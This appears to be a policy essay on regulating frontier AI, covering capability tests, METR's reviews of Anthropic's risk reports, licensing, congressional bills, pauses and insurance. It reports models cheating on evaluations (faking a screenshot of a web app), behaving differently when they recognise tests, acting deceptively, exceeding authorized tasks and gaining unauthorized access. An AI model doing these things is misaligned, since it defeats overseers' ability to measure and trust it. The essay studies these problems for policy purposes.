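A dangerous capability raises risk for as long as a model has it. For harm to occur, someone must also want to misuse the model or the model must act badly by itself, and the remaining safeguards must fail. A high score on a test for the capability therefore doesn't show that harm will follow. A low score is more informative, provided it is accurate, because a model that cannot plan an attack will not carry one out.

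Capability tests do well on one requirement for a good indicator, because developers have tied actions to particular results. In August 2026 OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had paused some internal work until it had better security (Fortune (2026)). But the company chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided how to respond.

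Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research, because faster research could make later models dangerous sooner than anyone expects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic had also updated the threshold between its February and August reports. The change may have been an improvement, but a threshold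 that the company can revise is a weak basis for a rule.

Models can also make test results unreliable. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that had to update a web application produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work by itself. Regulators would then have had no score for one of the models that later took part in the July attack.

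A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose testers run a model 600 times and it never misbehaves. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%. But if it recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 60 runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises to 5%. If it recognizes every test, the runs provide no upper bound. Testers rarely know what share of the tests a model recognizes, so they cannot simply correct for it.

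XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagree about why newer models did better in the British test. Training may have improved, or newer models may be more aware of being tested. Either would produce cleaner test results, so running more of the same tests will not show which explanation is right. Monitoring the models in ordinary use could, as long as somebody checks enough of that use.

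A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In Anthropic's four cases, the models might have held back if they had understood that the systems were real. Tests may therefore overstate some dangers and understate others, and a regulator cannot treat a test score as a cautious estimate without knowing which error is larger.

### METR's October review

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk as low because it considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, thinks severe and widespread misalignment would probably have been noticed, and expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm.

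Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

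These conclusions are consistent. A passenger might feel safe in a car with doubtful brakes if its engine could not push it past walking pace, but not after someone fitted a bigger engine. Developers release more capable models every few months, so reassurance based on limited capability does not last long. It also depends on measuring capability correctly. Anthropic lists two relevant limitations of its report: models could have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and they could change suddenly as they grow.

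The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. An earlier METR review was also critical, finding in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research (METR, 2026).

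Part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed on what counts as good evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in July, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. The FAA can check a launch company's expected casualties because both sides accept the same calculation, whereas an AI auditor has to judge an argument, and two competent auditors may reach different answers.

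### Should rules wait for evidence?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that a policy that heavily commits a government should address risks supported by strong evidence.

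Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this demand can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that too little evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule but is a reason to pass process rules sooner. They list fifteen process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

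Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers advise them not to write down dangers that could later appear in court. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and many have worked for the industry or taken its money. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the opposing article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose, and they compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The ties were worth disclosing, but they do not make the article's argument wrong, and the tobacco comparison is unfair to critics of the AI industry such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

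Another of their examples, the space shuttle Challenger, showed warning signs before it broke up in 1986, but managers gave too much weight to successful flights. This differs slightly from their own conclusion, that the evidence looked good until disaster struck. Challenger's nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the record was never very reassuring, and engineers had already found damage to the rubber seals that later failed.

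Critics object that process rules burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what they propose. That is less true of smaller developers, and paperwork can take time from the few people who work on safety. Critics also worry that information gathered under light rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, people will have concluded from it that heavier rules are necessary. This is a good answer if the information is sound, but raw counts of incidents could easily mislead legislators, as counts of steamboat deaths would have.

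The two sides are closer on process rules than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also asked for incident reports, monitoring and a registry, although they did not say what regulators should do about them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes reducing uncertainty an aim of policy. SB 53 is largely a process law, of a kind both sides could accept. Its failure to cover the July attack shows that a process rule can also require too much evidence, by making a report mandatory only after someone is hurt.

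Those who want early limits on frontier AI and those who want to wait for more evidence remain divided over substantive rules. Gene-drive mosquitoes stay in the laboratory while regulators wait for more evidence, but AI companies keep releasing stronger models, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Early limits could still be a mistake, since a bad rule could do harm for years and a delay could deprive people of useful medicines or software. But because the public bears the risk of waiting, those who want to wait should say what evidence would change their minds, just as the drafters of a moratorium should say what would end it.

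A process rule could help supply that evidence by requiring developers to report every case in which a model gains unauthorized access or a safeguard fails, along with the number of runs in which it could have happened. If the regulator wanted no more than one unauthorized access per 100,000 such runs, it could tighten a developer's limits after four or more, as in the drone example. That test assumes that runs are independent, which they are not when agents copy one another. The regulator should therefore count a joint attack as one incident, however many agents took part, and investigate it separately.

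## Licences, staged release and pauses for frontier AI

A regulator can tighten a developer's limits only if the developer needs permission to do something. The FAA, for example, gives drone operators permission to fly. For frontier AI, a government could require permission at any of five stages, from the start of training to the day anyone can download the model.

### What can still be undone at each stage

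| Stage | What the developer can reverse | What it cannot | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | It can stop and delete the model | Anything the model did outside its training environment | Gene drive in an indoor cage |
| Internal use | It can withdraw the model from staff | Flaws in code the model wrote or in later models it helped to build | Gene drive in an outdoor cage |
| Limited release | It can cut off each customer | What customers have already learned or done | Drones flying under a waiver |
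| General release | It can cut off everyone | Harm already done, and rival models trained on its answers | Drones in routine use |
| Release of weights | Almost nothing | Every downloaded copy | Gene drive after release |

In July 2026 two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Such a switch would help at the first four stages but would not affect weights that other people are running on their own computers.

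Unlike a gene drive, released weights normally spread only when people choose to copy and run them. But copying is free, and a user with modest skill can often remove the safeguards with further training. A regulator who wants the strictest rules for the last irreversible step, as WHO advises for mosquitoes, should therefore apply them to the release of weights.

Some of the danger from frontier AI comes before general release, the obvious point at which to require a licence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests, which a licence for public release would not have covered. Outsiders also find internal use the hardest stage to observe.

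A limited release is safer than a general one, but it provides little evidence about misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use a model for a deadly attack. A general release to 100 million users would include about 1,000 such people, while a limited release to 1,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including even one, and less if the developer had vetted them. A limited release without incidents therefore shows mainly that the model does not often go wrong when well-meaning people use it.

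### Two models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, because it judged the model exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them.

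About two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The restricted release had given defenders a useful head start, but two months is not long for a hospital or a water company to repair old software.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

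Each company decided for itself, mainly on the basis of its own tests. Both gave up too much for the decisions to be only publicity. But OpenAI had a newer model on sale within weeks, so the episode is weak evidence that it would hold a model back for a year. The public also cannot tell how many models with similar results the companies released. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by outside assessors they choose.

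### Federal reviews and the White House accord

The Mythos announcement led to a marked shift in attitude among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for federal agencies to assess frontier models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

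The system may not be fully voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Department of Commerce told Anthropic it would need export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. If that is right, a developer that declined a voluntary review would have to consider what else the department might restrict. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were unclear. By October the government had not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

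A launch company can read the FAA's limit on expected casualties, calculate its own figure and dispute the result. An AI developer cannot do this if the licensing criteria are unpublished, and the public cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe or because the company had friends in government.

In September, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". It contained four commitments but set no dates for them. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the dates were set in December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do the following:

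- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These are deadlines for setting up safety checks, and none depends on what the checks find. A company could hire its auditor on time and release a model the next day, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish.

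The Super Intelligence Force, as the government calls the task force behind the accord, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of problems would not be tolerated, but that its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

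The European Union regulates frontier AI without requiring a licence. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall could not retrieve weights that had already been published.

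### Three bills in Congress

OpenAI asked for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but governments then turned towards requiring companies to publish their own safety plans. California nearly adopted stricter rules in 2024. The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

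*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Lori Trahan |
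| Condition for release | Government approval | Federal safety standards, with a power to block | No binding federal standards, but a power to block |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verifiers |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them | No |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act came from a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

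The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to wait if it cannot satisfy the government, while the FRONTIER Act lets the developer go ahead unless the government finds the model dangerous. This difference would matter less if frontier AI had a long accident record, because both sides would argue from the same figures. Without a record, neither side can prove much, so the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

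In October, Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would have let officials block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 51 people amounts to about 0.05 expected deaths, some 500 times the limit on expected casualties for a rocket launch, but an official would struggle to call that risk imminent. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

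Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would work better. Competition could well produce better tests, but catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are careless. If each of a verifier's ten clients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, the verifier would go a century on average before the first one.

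Verifiers would compete for the business of developers who want to pass. Under the June draft, large developers would have had to retain a licensed verifier (Cybersecurity Dive), and Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 also collected their fees from the owners of the boats they inspected. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning verifiers to developers and by testing the verifiers, for example by giving them models with deliberately planted dangerous behaviour.

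Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to do the tests. That agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, has a budget of $15 million, according to Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year.

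By a rough estimate, CAISI's present budget might just cover an assessment of each release, but testing before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would require, would need something like $75 million a year. This assumes that six developers each release four models a year, that one assessment occupies ten people for six weeks, and that each person costs $400,000 a year including computing. The 24 assessments would need about 31 people and cost $12.5 million. Testing five internal versions for every release as well would raise the total to about 190 people and $75 million.

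The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If developers replaced their models every six months, three generations would pass in that time. A 2025 Senate bill, whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would have started with a testing programme and then had officials use the results to draft licensing rules. That order is sensible, and the SAFE AI Act could get some of the benefit by starting tests at once and making the standards binding later.

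More than a dozen organizations, including Consumer Reports, had written to Senate leaders in September asking for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards, so it does not meet the first demand. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting both.

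### Does size indicate danger?

Most of these laws apply only to developers or models above a certain size, because regulators do not want to examine every student project. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

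6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

| Law or bill | Training operations | Money | Would the operations test cover Llama 3.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million yearly revenue for the fuller duties | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10²⁶ | $50 million revenue, $1 billion development spending | No |

The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill's June draft defined a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers changed that definition in seven weeks, which suggests they were choosing how many companies to cover and had no estimate of where the danger begins.

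Training operations are a useful measure because a developer can estimate them before training starts, an inspector can check them against computer logs, and models with more training are usually more capable. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, below even the European cut-off. Meanwhile, the largest models will probably keep growing, so a fixed cut-off would also cover more and more models that are harmless by the standards of the day.

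The measure also doesn't account for what happens after training. A model can often do better if it has more time to work on each problem, and many copies working together may do things that one copy cannot. The training data matters too, since a small model trained mostly on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

Revenue is a worse indicator than development spending. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a frontier model and use it internally while earning almost no revenue. A rule based on spending would cover that company. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors said that tying coverage to research investment would let smaller firms spend their time building instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Obernolte). Basing coverage on spending is reasonable as long as dangerous models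 remain expensive to make.

Size cut-offs have the same fault as the 250-gram limit for drones, which makes no allowance for a heavier drone that is soft. A regulator can use them to choose which models to test first, but it should use the test results to decide which models to restrict. A developer of any size should also have to run a short set of capability tests before publishing weights, because publication cannot be undone. The regulator could supply the tests, so a small company would need only a few days to run them.

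### Pauses and the promise Anthropic dropped

From 2023, Anthropic's policy was to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision as one of the reasons for a November statement it organized, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

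As a moratorium, Anthropic's original promise was better designed than many laws. The pause would begin when a model reached a specified level of ability and end when there were adequate safeguards for that level. But the promise lacked an enforcer who would not lose money from a pause. The biologists of 1974 had no law to restrain them either, but they all stopped together and expected the pause to be short, whereas Anthropic faced the prospect of stopping alone for an unknown time.

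Legislators have proposed bans and pauses that would bind every developer. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to enforce the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress had no timetable for voting on it or on two other AI bills, Stanciuc reported that month (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On 7 December, California legislators introduced a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

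It is hard to decide what a ban on superintelligence or AI self-improvement should cover. An inspector can weigh particles going into the stratosphere, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a developer would always have reason to say that its model fell just short. Self-improvement is easier to define but comes in degrees. AI already writes much of the code at the leading developers, so a ban on any AI contribution to later models would stop most current work. If the ban covered only research done without people, developers could easily avoid it by having someone approve each step without reading it.

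The SAFE AI Act is more flexible. Under it, CAISI could require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would slow development without stopping it. If the length of task a model can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. Under a limit of one doubling a year, it would grow less than threefold, and regulators would have more time to study each level before the next.

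Limits on inputs, such as chips, would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because an inspector can count chips before training begins. But input limits would be less effective, because developers also make progress by improving their methods. If half of progress came from more computing power and half from better methods, freezing computing power would lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight. The effect could be larger, since researchers need chips for experiments, or smaller if AI got much better at finding new methods.

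An AI pause also needs an exit test that a developer could pass. If a pause lasted until a developer proved that its model would never try to escape control, it would in practice be a ban. A better condition would be that the developer's monitoring catches at least 99% of sabotage attempts. By the rule of three, catching all of 300 planted attempts would show this with 95% confidence for attempts of that kind. Real attempts might be subtler, so the people who plant the test attempts should work independently of the people who built the monitor and keep trying new methods.

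Safety research would have to continue during the pause, and some of it needs the strongest models. The simplest exception would allow tests on existing models in secure facilities while prohibiting larger training runs. These tests would not show how a much stronger model would behave, so development should resume with a limited step rather than at full speed.

### Competition, capture and the cost of delay

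The usual objection to licences and pauses is that rivals would gain. This is a strong argument against one company stopping alone. It is weaker against a US rule, because all American developers would face the same delay and the government could apply the rule to foreign models sold in the country. But the rule would not slow development abroad, and the United States could lose its lead during a long pause. A review of a few weeks would matter little unless the leading developers in different countries were almost equally advanced.

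Many people in the industry want a wider agreement. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. A related bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. Any later agreement would need this information.

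Verification is the hardest part of such an agreement. Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so governments have a fair chance of detecting them. They could not detect a better training method, or tell from outside whether a data centre was serving customers or training a new model. Inspectors inside the companies could do both, and Schiff (2026) calls for independent monitors there in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Rival governments would be much slower to admit each other's inspectors, because the same access would help the inspectors steal model weights. A first agreement might therefore cover only the number of chips in the largest data centres, even though this would leave better training methods unrestricted.

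Delay also has a cost in lost benefits. Suppose that a new model would help doctors and researchers to save 10,000 lives a year, and a licence review took 60 days:

10,000 × 60/365 ≈ 1,640 lives

If the worst plausible accident would kill a million people, the review would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that accident by more than about 1 in 600. A year's pause would have to reduce it by more than about 1 in 100. Nobody knows whether either would achieve this, but these thresholds are a reason to prefer short reviews to long pauses unless the risk is high. A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by letting hospitals and laboratories use the model during the review. This would be a poor idea if the main danger was that the model might act against its users.

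Critics of licensing also fear regulatory capture, in which companies come to shape the decisions of the regulator that is supposed to control them. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors, so they might welcome a licence that new competitors could not get. Size cut-offs partly address this, because a small company would not need a licence until it had grown, but they do not protect a company that is about to exceed the cut-off. A regulator that oversees six large companies will also hire some of its experts from them.

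Capture can also make rules too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained policies the company had advocated openly since June, but that does not show the policies were strong enough. Even a company that is sincere about safety has an interest in a high threshold for blocking models if it expects to be regulated, so legislators should get an independent estimate of how often the threshold would be met.

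### Could insurance be sized in advance?

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. Compulsory insurance could raise that amount, but someone has to decide how much cover to require.

Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, before the first full-scale American plant started up. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would offer about $60 million of cover for each reactor. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy that much and had the government provide the next $500 million. Together these would have paid for 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case. The amount of cover depended on what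 insurers would offer and hardly at all on the estimated damage.

Maximum probable loss, the method used for space launches, would not give a reliable figure for AI. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing at least $1 billion of damage, and the law requires cover for any loss with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance. The amount of cover required depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely.

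| If a loss ten times larger is | Cover required |
|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | $10 billion |
| 10 times less likely | $100 billion |
| 5 times less likely | $730 billion |

All three rows fit the same estimate for a $1 billion loss, and no data exist to choose between them. The launch calculation is similarly uncertain, but physics limits how much debris one rocket can scatter. No comparable limit applies to how many computers a cyberattack could reach.

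Insurers can price smaller losses more accurately, because data breaches, fraud and business interruptions are common enough for claims to build up within a year or two. A premium that rose after each unauthorized access would give developers a reason to prevent the next one. For larger losses, a law could follow the one Congress passed in 1975, which began replacing the government's share of nuclear cover with payments that every reactor operator must make after a serious accident at any plant. If six AI developers each had to pay up to $5 billion after a disaster, up to $30 billion would be available without anyone having to estimate the chance of one. Each developer would also have a financial reason to ask what the others were releasing.

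Such a pool could fail when it was most needed. After a reactor accident, most other reactors can still earn money, but a disaster caused by one AI model might lead governments to shut down similar models everywhere, and the companies would lose their income just when they had to pay. Developers should therefore have to set aside some of the money beforehand, in assets whose value does not depend on AI.
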